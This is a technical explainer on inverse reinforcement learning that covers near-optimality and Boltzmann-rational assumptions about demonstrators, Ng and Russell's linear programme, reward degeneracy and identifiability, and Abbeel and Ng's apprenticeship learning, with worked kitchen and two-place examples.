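# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations and the assumption that people act near-optimally

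## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. Suppose a household robot watches a woman fill a coffee machine, press a button, wait and pour each morning. Nobody has told the robot that she wants coffee, but her behaviour is evidence that she does. An IRL program tries to turn that evidence into a reward function, a rule that represents her goals by giving a number to each state or action.

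In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward function, and the program finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward function is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed the inverse problem in 1998, and the wording that later authors quote comes from a paper he wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the problem as determining the reward function that an actor is optimising, given measurements of the actor's behaviour over time.

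*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Economists have also inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Like Russell's problem, both approaches assume that the actor is *optimising* something.

### A kitchen with two states

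IRL researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Arora and Doshi (2021) define its parts in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, and a kitchen with only two states can illustrate them all.

A state is the situation at one moment, here either coffee or no coffee. An action is something the person can do, here brew or wait. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, brewing produces coffee three times in four and otherwise changes nothing. Waiting never changes anything, and the pot never runs out once it is full. The woman's reward function gives 1 for each minute with coffee and 0 for each minute without. The discount factor, γ, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With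 γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 counts for 0.8 if it is a minute away and 0.64 if it is two minutes away.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from there on. Coffee for ever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5. If she has no coffee and always brews, she gets nothing this minute, then a three-in-four chance of a state worth 5 and a one-in-four chance of being back where she started. Her value V therefore satisfies

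V = 0.8 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × V),

which gives V = 3.75. The Q-value of an action is what she can expect if she takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Brewing now has a Q-value of 3.75. Waiting a minute and then brewing has a Q-value of 0.8 × 3.75, or 3. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, so a woman with this reward function brews.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior. Suppose a robot has a demonstration, meaning a recorded sequence of states and actions, in which a woman (the demonstrator) brews coffee whenever there is none. The robot looks for reward functions that make brewing the best thing to do. Let c be the reward for a minute with coffee, and suppose coffee is the only thing she might care about. Any positive c fits the demonstration. A negative c does not, because she would then do better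 to wait. Zero also fits, because every action would then be equally good. If the robot can rule out zero, it can conclude that she likes coffee, but not how much.

### A reward that works and a reward that is true

Researchers infer reward functions to help an artificial agent acquire skilled behaviour, or to find out what a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell had both purposes in mind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

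When the goal is imitation, the inferred reward function only has to produce good behaviour. Arora and Doshi's best-known example is a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers recorded an expert operator's flights, inferred how the operator traded off 24 features, and used the result to train the helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. If the helicopter flies well, it doesn't matter whether the operator really cared about those features in those proportions. Abbeel and Ng say in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method may never recover the expert's reward function, yet it performs close to the expert's level as measured by that unknown function. According to *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), most recent algorithms at that time had this more modest aim.

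The usual reason to infer a reward function rather than copy actions directly is that the reward function transfers better when the environment changes. A small change can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies and the machine can work out a new policy from it. Arora and Doshi credit this argument to Russell.

In preference inference, the researcher wants to know the reward function itself, so the inferred one has to be correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied so little that researchers could not tell from past data what Danes would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what they would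 choose under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off. "Better off" here means better off according to the inferred preferences, so if those are wrong, the conclusion is unsupported. Accurate inference matters for the same reason when a robot is meant to serve someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching a person who wants coffee should want that person to have it, rather than want coffee for itself. To serve the person well, the robot has to infer their wants correctly.

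A reward function can easily serve one of these purposes but not the other. Suppose the robot infers that the woman gets a reward of 1 for pressing the brew button, whatever comes out of the machine. In her kitchen as it stands, this reward function makes brewing optimal, which matches what the robot observed. If the machine then breaks for good, the inferred reward function still favours pressing the button, but the woman has no reason to press it because she wanted coffee. Rawat and Rust give a general way to construct such misleading reward functions, which is to set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. Under the standard model of noisy choice, this reward function reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the person really wants, but its predictions can fail once the transition probabilities change.

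A wrong assumption about how people behave does similar damage. Suppose the woman waits because she mistakenly believes the machine is already broken. A robot that assumes she has correct beliefs and acts optimally must conclude that coffee has zero or negative value to her. If its job is to imitate her, it waits too, as its designers intended, and they can check the result by comparing its behaviour with hers. If its job is to look after her, it stops offering coffee. More mornings of the same behaviour will not expose the mistake, because the wrong reward function predicts that behaviour every time. A wrong assumption about behaviour can thus make the inferred reward wrong without worsening its fit to the data, so the assumption matters much more when the reward has to be true.

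### Three strengths of the assumption

The near-optimality assumption is that the demonstrator's behaviour earns the most reward possible, or close to it, by the demonstrator's own reward function, so a man who burns his toast because he likes it burnt is behaving optimally. Researchers use three versions of the assumption, which differ in strength.

The strictest version is that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Define the gap of a policy π under a reward function R as

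gap(R, π) = (the highest value any policy can earn under R) − (the value π earns under R).

Exact optimality means that the gap is zero under the true reward function. This is not literally true of people at anything difficult. Rawat and Rust point out that human chess players are not perfect optimisers, because a program beats all of them.

A looser version allows a gap of at most ε. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build a method on this version in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. (They define the gap with discounted visit frequencies, which differs from the formula above only by a constant factor.) For each demonstrator, they keep every reward function under which that person's gap is no more than ε. With several demonstrators, they keep only the reward functions that meet this condition for all of them, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set but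 never enlarge it. They have to fix the overall scale of the rewards first, because otherwise scaling down all the rewards could make any gap smaller than ε. The method doesn't require a theory of why people fall short of optimal behavior, but someone has to choose an ε large enough to cover the demonstrators' true gaps.

The third version, and the usual one in current work, is that the demonstrator is noisily optimal: better actions are more likely, but any action can happen. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the motive, which is that real behavioural data contain suboptimal actions and strict optimality leaves no room for them. The standard form is the Boltzmann-rational model:

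P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Take two actions worth 1 and 0. At β = 0 the person chooses between them 50/50, as if by tossing a coin. At β = 1 the split is about 73/27, and at β = 5 about 99/1. As β grows without limit, the model turns back into exact optimality.

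The formula can also be used to infer strengths of preference from how often someone chooses each action, because the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals β times the difference in their Q-values. Mistakes therefore help to show how much better one action is than another. If β is 1 and a demonstrator takes the worse of two actions 27 times in 100, the difference is about 1, whereas a demonstrator who never errs shows only which action is best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a related result for people who are still learning a task. If an observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour vanishes with time, the observer can infer the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead guarantees a limit on how far the inferred reward function can be from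 the true one.

But the observer must know β. If the same 73/27 split comes from someone whose β is 5, the difference in value is only 0.2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging the noise level in this way multiplies the whole reward function by a constant. This error is fairly benign because it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but that assumes everything else in the model is right.

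The kitchen example shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Suppose the woman brews 68% of the time when there is no coffee and waits the other 32%. The robot must estimate c, her reward for a minute with coffee.

| What the robot assumes | What it concludes about c |
|---|---|
| She is exactly optimal | 0: she would mix her actions only if she were indifferent |
| She loses at most 1 unit of value | Somewhere between about −0.3 and 2.5 |
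| She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | About 1 |
| She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 | About 0.2 |

(The Boltzmann rows use the Q-values of someone who acts optimally after the present choice; some methods assume that the noise continues, which changes the numbers a little.) The behaviour is the same in all four rows. Strict optimality gives a confident answer that is badly wrong if she is merely dithering, and the bounded gap gives an answer too cautious to show whether she likes coffee. The Boltzmann model is a sensible compromise for many purposes, but it describes an odd sort of imperfect person, who must, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes, know the exact value of every action and then choose at random. Economists read the same formula differently. They assume that the person always takes the best action, but for reasons that the observer can only partly see.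 On that reading, the woman who waits is not making a mistake, and may have a reason the observer can't see, such as a headache.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants. A woman who brews coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting it, or she may dislike coffee and be consistently bad at avoiding it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. To choose between them, a robot watching her has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour.

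Observed behavior also cannot determine both a person's goal and their beliefs, so one of them has to be assumed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server's goal was to win the game, and used the choice of serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. Anderson and colleagues attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. IRL usually does the reverse, taking the beliefs as known and correct and inferring the goal. Either approach can work, but Rawat and Rust conclude that a unique answer requires strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that researchers can relax some assumptions about human rationality, but that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality.

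When IRL takes the demonstrator to be optimal, it also assumes, usually without stating it, that she acts *in isolation*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as acting as if no robot existed. All three strengths of the optimality assumption normally share this premise, because they all start from values calculated for a person doing the task alone. The premise may do no harm with recorded taxi routes, since drivers have little reason to care what a program will later infer from their turns. In the kitchen, though, the robot is present. If the woman expects it to make the coffee, and brewing takes her any effort, her best action is to wait. A robot that calculates her Q-values as though she were alone will count each morning she waits as evidence that she does not want coffee.

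## Ng and Russell's method: rewards that make observed behaviour optimal

The kitchen robot had only one unknown, c, so it could try different values and see which ones made brewing the best choice. That approach fails when there are hundreds of unknown rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave a condition that a reward function meets if and only if it makes the observed policy optimal. The condition works for any world with finitely many states. They assumed that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, which is the strictest version of the near-optimality assumption. In the basic case, the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

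### From the Bellman equation to a condition on rewards

We assume that reward depends only on the state, and write R for the list of rewards, one per state. We number the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is action 1, even if she brews in one state and waits in another. P₁ is a table whose rows give, for each state, the chances of each next state if she acts as observed. P_a is the corresponding table for another action a. V is the list of state values under her policy.

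The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next. This is the Bellman equation for her policy:

V = R + γP₁V.

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP₁)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Because γ is below 1, there is always exactly one solution:

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Each row of (I − γP₁)⁻¹ holds the discounted number of times she will visit each state from one starting state, so the equation multiplies these visit counts by the rewards.

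Her policy is optimal exactly when she cannot gain by changing her action in any state. The Q-values of action a are R + γP_aV, so optimality requires

R + γP₁V ≥ R + γP_aV

in every state and for every other action a. R drops out, because she collects the reward for the present state whatever she does next. Dividing by γ leaves P₁V ≥ P_aV, which means that no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. Putting in the solution for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

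(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The observer knows everything in this expression except R. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the inequalities are linear in the rewards. With 25 states and four actions there are 75 inequalities, and a computer can very quickly search the rewards that satisfy them all.

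### A demonstrator who always goes to B

In a simple example, the world has two places, A and B. Each minute the demonstrator collects the reward of the place she is in, R_A or R_B, and then chooses where to spend the next minute. She always chooses B.

Both rows of P₁ are (0, 1), since she is certain to be in B next. Both rows of the table for the other action, going to A, are (1, 0). The difference is (−1, 1) in each row, so in both places the condition is V_B − V_A ≥ 0. From B she collects R_B for ever, which is worth R_B/(1 − γ). From A she collects R_A once and R_B from the next minute on, which is worth R_A + γR_B/(1 − γ). Subtracting one from the other leaves R_B − R_A, so the condition becomes

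R_B ≥ R_A.

The pairs (R_A, R_B) = (0, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−5, −4) all pass. The last describes someone who dislikes both places but dislikes B slightly less. The pairs (0, 0) and (7, 7) also pass, although they give her no reason to prefer either place.

### One slip

Now suppose that she prefers B but makes one mistake. When she is in A she goes to B, as before, but when she is in B she absent-mindedly goes to A. An observer who assumes exact optimality has to treat both moves as correct. The move from A requires V_B ≥ V_A, and the move from B requires V_A ≥ V_B, so the two values must be equal. Since V_A = R_A + γV_B and V_B = R_B + γV_A, equal values mean equal rewards:

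R_A = R_B.

The observer concludes that she doesn't care where she is.

A rare slip has the same effect as a frequent one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a rule for policies that mix actions, under which every action the demonstrator ever takes must be as good as her best one. Leaving B once in a thousand times therefore implies indifference, just as waiting 32% of the time did in the kitchen.

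With more places, a mistake can also lead the observer to infer a false preference. Add a third place, C, and suppose her true rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. She can go anywhere from anywhere and should always go to B, but from C she mistakenly goes to A. Only rewards with R_A = R_B ≥ R_C then satisfy the condition. The observer can no longer tell that she prefers B to A, and wrongly concludes that she likes A at least as much as C.

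The mathematics gives no sign of the error, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities however erratic the demonstrator is. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the method, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further research.

### Degeneracy

Even when the demonstrator acts perfectly, far too many reward functions make her observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. In the two-place world, if each reward lies between −1 and 1, seeing her complete policy rules out exactly half of the possible reward pairs.

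Some of the surplus is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. The first is like switching from dollars to cents, and the second is like paying someone a fixed allowance whatever they do. Amin and Singh therefore count (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same reward function. By that standard (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) are also the same, so the only real ambiguity in the two-place world is whether the person has a preference at all.

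The third place creates a more serious ambiguity. If she makes no mistakes and always goes to B, the condition becomes R_B ≥ R_A and R_B ≥ R_C, which doesn't determine how R_A compares with R_C. A robot that only has to copy her can ignore this, but if the road to B closes, it can't infer whether to take her to A or C.

In Amin and Singh's maze example, an agent takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. This behaviour could mean that only x has a reward, or that another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Even more reward functions fit the behaviour if rewards can depend on actions as well as states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer can then fit the data by giving a positive reward to whatever the demonstrator did and zero to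 everything else.

### The linear programme

To pick one reward function from the set, Ng and Russell suggested two heuristics. The first is to prefer rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, on the grounds that such rewards explain her choice most strongly. The second is to prefer small rewards, by subtracting a penalty λ times the sum of their absolute values, which tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. Together they give this problem:

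maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to (P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every state s.

Here P₁(s) and P_a(s) are the rows for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions she did not take. Without the limit R_max, the margin could grow indefinitely, because doubling all the rewards doubles it. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

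In the two-place world the margin is R_B − R_A in each state, so with R_max = 1 the programme maximises

2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|).

Each unit by which R_B rises above zero or R_A falls below it gains 2 and adds λ to the penalty. If λ is below 2, the optimum is at the limits, R_A = −1 and R_B = 1. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero. With three places and a demonstrator who always goes to B, the programme maximises three times the gap between R_B and the larger of R_A and R_C, minus the penalty.

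| Penalty λ | Two places: (R_A, R_B) | Three places: (R_A, R_B, R_C) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Between 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The demonstrator behaves the same way in every row, and only the observer's choice of λ changes. Whenever the rewards are not all zero, the three-place solution gives A and C equal rewards. The demonstration gave no evidence that they are equal, and this would be wrong for the woman who gets 0.5 from C and nothing from A.

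The margin heuristic is open to a similar objection. Someone who never errs always chooses the better of two places, however small the difference, so perfect behaviour contains no information about the size of the margin. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the two heuristics as choices that make the solution unique. It proposes requiring a strict margin instead, which excludes the zero reward. With a strict margin, the slip would require V_A to exceed V_B and V_B to exceed V_A, so the programme has no solution and the observer learns that something is wrong.

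Degeneracy is still a problem for newer methods. Kim and colleagues allow each demonstrator to fall short of optimal behaviour by a stated amount, and find that a constant reward, equal for every state and action, always remains in their set of possible rewards. A solver may return this reward because of how it breaks ties.

### Features and recorded trajectories

A table of rewards is impossible when there are infinitely many states, as there are for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore describes each state by a few measured features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

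R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

The unknowns are now the d weights. A policy's value is the sum, with these same weights, of the values it would have if each feature alone were the reward, so the problem remains linear. The observer checks the condition at a sample of states, since it is impossible to check infinitely many.

The features may be unable to express the true reward, and then no useful set of weights satisfies every inequality. The algorithm therefore allows violations but penalises them. Martin explains in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a negative margin counts double in the total.

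This also makes the method somewhat tolerant of slips. Suppose there are four places and the demonstrator goes to B from A, B and C, but goes to A from D. The strict condition forces R_A = R_B. The softened programme instead adds the margins at three places and subtracts twice the violation at the fourth. If there is one feature for each place and every weight lies between −1 and 1, its solution has R_B = 1 and R_A = −1. With only two places, a slip at one still gives R_A = R_B, because twice the violation is larger than the margin at the other. The factor of two is another heuristic and isn't based on an estimate of how often people err.

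The third algorithm deals with the usual practical case, in which the observer has only recorded runs and not the full policy. The Gradient sets out the steps:

1. For each feature, average the discounted total over the demonstrator's runs. These averages are her feature expectations, and the same weighted sum as before turns them into an estimate of her policy's value.
2. Start with a random policy, simulate it and estimate its value in the same way.
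3. Use a linear programme to find the weights that put the demonstrator's value as far as possible above the values of all the policies tried so far.
4. Find the best policy under those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the list and return to step 3.

Each new policy is the one that scores highest under the current guess at the reward, and the next guess is chosen to make the demonstrator's behaviour score higher than that policy. The method compares whole policies from a common starting point, so the observer doesn't need to know what the demonstrator would do in states she never visits. Abbeel and Ng later built their apprenticeship learning method on a similar max-margin step.

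### Tests with programs as demonstrators

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small problems. The settings appear in a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and tries to reach the upper right, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square has a reward. The Gradient reproduces Ng and Russell's results for different penalties. The inferred reward becomes simpler as λ rises.

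The second is the mountain-car task, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for every step until it gets there. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, but the inferred reward is built from 26 bell-shaped functions of position alone. The third problem is a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1, and it tests the algorithm for recorded runs. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise, and the true reward is 1 inside a small square in one corner and 0 elsewhere.

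In the re-implementation, Shaz-5 recovered a close approximation to the true reward on the grid and its general shape for the mountain car. The solutions on the continuous grid were reasonable. Shaz-5 gives no error figures for any of the three.

These conditions favour the method. The demonstrator on the grid is a program that has already learned the task from the true reward, so it isn't subject to the causes of human error. The grid's true reward is also zero almost everywhere, and the penalty favours rewards of that form.

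Amin and Singh gave the linear programme a harder test, still with a perfect demonstrator. On a 10-by-10 grid, they gave one random square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. They ran the programme on 100 random mazes with a range of penalties, repeating each combination 20 times, and measured the largest error on any square. Even the best combination of maze and penalty had an average error above 5. Ignoring the behaviour and guessing 5 for every square would have given an error of exactly 5. The measure is harsh because it counts only the worst square, and this error matters less if the aim is only to copy the agent.

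### Watching in more than one environment

An observer can gather evidence that rules out some of the rewards that fit, instead of choosing among them. In Amin and Singh's maze example, the observer moves the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, y must have a reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, that reward must be at least about a fifth of the reward for x, because the agent chose y over x to get a reward seven steps sooner.

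*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) turns this idea into a procedure that recovers the whole reward function. It assumes that a person has the same underlying rewards in every task, and that the observer can add known task rewards to them. One reference place has a reward of zero. From every other place, the person can either stay for ever or move to the reference place for ever. If the observer adds a bonus of 0.5 for being in C and the person stays, their own reward for C must be at least −0.5; if they leave, it is at most −0.5. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards, and one task can test every place at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01, however many places there are.

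The procedure depends heavily on correct answers. Suppose her true reward for C is 0.3, and the first task, with no bonus, tests whether it is above or below zero. If she leaves C by mistake, the observer discards every value above zero. Even if all her later answers are correct, the estimate will rise towards zero but never pass it, so the error will remain at least 0.3 no matter how many tasks follow.

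An observer usually cannot design the tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, including the least helpful. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the machine makes a mistake, meaning that its proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. With d unknown rewards, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes over any number of tasks, while any algorithm can be forced to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε). The machine may still never learn the true reward function. If every task is the same, it can keep copying the first demonstration without making another mistake, so it learns nothing more about the rewards.

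Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator whose choices are noisy. She maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which leads to the Boltzmann formula, with Q-values that allow for her future noise. They prove that the reward functions that fit her policy π in a single environment are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and v can be any list of numbers, one per state. With v set to zero, this is the misleading logarithmic reward function that Rawat and Rust describe. In the two-place world there are four unknown rewards, one for each action in each place. Her policy supplies only two numbers, the probability of choosing B from each place, so two remain free.

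Because of this freedom, two different rewards can produce the same behaviour at one value of γ and different behaviour at another. Suppose γ is 0.8 and β is 5. A woman who gets 1 for every minute she spends in B will choose B 98% of the time. So will a woman who doesn't care where she is but gets 0.8 each time she chooses B. An observer can't tell them apart from any amount of data from this environment. But suppose the observer also sees the woman on days when she is more impatient and γ is 0.5. If she likes being in B, she will now choose it only 92% of the time, because that reward arrives a minute later and is discounted more heavily. She will still choose it 98% of the time if what she likes is choosing B.

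Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, behaviour observed under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determines the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the two differ enough to separate present rewards from future ones. One environment can be enough if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-place world, the log odds of choosing B are then βγ(R_B − R_A), which gives the difference in rewards.

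These results hold only if the observer has the right behavioural model, including the value of β. Suppose impatience also makes the woman careless, so that β falls from 5 to 3.1 on her hurried days. If she likes only the act of choosing B, she will choose it 92% of the time on those days. An observer who still believes β is 5 will conclude that she likes *being* in B, and this wrong answer will look secure because the solution is unique.

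Adding demonstrators can help in the same way as adding environments. Kim and colleagues prove that several imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of rewards as far as a perfect one would, even if none of them is close to optimal. Their mistakes must differ in suitable ways, and the observer must state almost exactly how far short of optimal each demonstrator who helps narrow the set falls. This would require knowing how badly people perform under a reward function that is still unknown.

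When two agents act together, each can change the other's environment by changing its own behaviour. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) extends Ng and Russell's condition to this setting, where transition probabilities depend on both agents' actions. The observing agent follows a fixed policy, watches the other agent's response and infers which rewards would make that response optimal. The paper constructs an environment in which observing one such response is enough to identify the true reward function, up to scaling and an added constant. The inference is valid only if the other agent responds optimally to the fixed policy, and a person can do that only if she has worked out what the observing agent will do.

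## Apprenticeship learning: performing as well as the demonstrator

The apprenticeship learning method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 avoids the problem of degeneracy because the program only has to perform about as well as the demonstrator, whichever reward function is the true one. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, safe distances, lane preferences and other factors. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not say how much weight each factor should get. Engineers usually adjusted such weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. Replaying a recorded drive would not work, because the traffic is different every time.

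### Matching feature expectations

Like Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features. The designer chooses the k features, such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car", and scales each to lie between 0 and 1. The true values, w*, of the weights w₁ to w_k are unknown. Their absolute values add up to at most 1, so no reward is larger than 1.

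The same weights turn a policy's feature expectations, μ(π), into its value:

V(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π), or w·μ(π) for short.

In the two-place world from earlier, with γ = 0.8, every run starts in A. The features are "in A" and "in B", and the demonstrator's true weights on them are 0 and 1. She correctly goes from A to B, but every time she then makes the slip described earlier and goes back to A. Her discounted time is 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + … = 2.78 minutes in A and 2.22 minutes in B, so her value is 2.22. If she went to B and stayed there, it would be 4.

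Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. A near match is almost as good. Suppose the learner's policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers, and the last step holds because the length of w* is at most 1. The learner can thus ignore what the demonstrator wants and simply aim for her feature expectations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, still presents apprenticeship learning in this form.

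### The max-margin loop

Standard programs can find the best policy for a given reward function, but they can't directly find a policy with given feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng therefore used a loop much like Ng and Russell's procedure for recorded runs. Each round first finds the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t. It then finds the best policy under those weights. The loop stops once t is at most ε.

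The limit on the length of w makes the search for weights a quadratic programme, where Ng and Russell had used a linear one. It also makes the margin t the distance from the demonstrator's feature expectations to those of the nearest mixture of policies found so far. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end, so its feature expectations are the weighted average of theirs. When the loop stops, some mixture has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's, and a final quadratic programme finds it. A designer who doesn't want the robot to pick its policy at random can look through the policies instead. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list does at most ε worse than the demonstrator, and the designer never has to examine more than k + 1 of them.

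Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version, the projection method, which doesn't need to solve a quadratic programme at each iteration. It keeps one running mixture of policies, with feature expectations μ̄. Each iteration estimates the weights as w = μ_E − μ̄ and finds the best policy under w. It then moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the straight line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations.

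In the two-place world, suppose the first policy is to stay in A, which gives feature expectations of (5, 0). The demonstrator's are (2.78, 2.22), so the first guess at the weights is w = (−2.22, 2.22). Under these weights the best policy is to go to B and stay there, which gives (1, 4). The demonstrator's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so one round is enough. The learner goes to B and stays there in five runs out of nine, and stays in A in the other four. It never alternates between the places as she does, but it earns 2.22 on average, the same as she does.

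In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the loop as a contest in which the search for weights trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator from the learner, and the search for a policy looks for behaviour that the classifier will mistake for the demonstrator's. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains language models to reason in a similar way. A critic learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's, while the model learns to produce answers like the expert's.

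### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems. The first limits the number of rounds. If the demonstrator's feature expectations are known exactly, both versions stop after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O( ) means "up to a constant factor". The proof works by showing that every round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a certain fraction. With 15 features and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, that fraction is only 0.03%, and the explicit formula in the proof allows about 11,000 rounds. In their driving test, Abbeel and Ng ran 30.

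The second theorem deals with the fact that the observer has to estimate the feature expectations by averaging over m demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than ε if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The bound comes from requiring the average of every feature to be accurate at once. The largest possible return is 1/(1−γ), so an error of a tenth of it means ε(1−γ) = 0.1. With 15 features and 95% confidence, the bound is

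2 × 15/0.1² × log(2 × 15/0.05) = 3,000 × 6.4,

or about 19,000 demonstrations. At two minutes each, this would take nearly 27 days of non-stop driving. The driving test used a single two-minute drive for each style. The theorem gives a number that is always sufficient, so a much smaller one may do in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why one drive was enough.

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) gives a much smaller bound on the demonstration data needed by a learner that sees only features and must discover the transition probabilities by trial and error. The bound counts single recorded moments, drawn independently, instead of whole demonstrations. It grows as (WH/ε)², where H = 1/(1−γ) and W limits the size of the weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, it no longer depends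 on the number of features.

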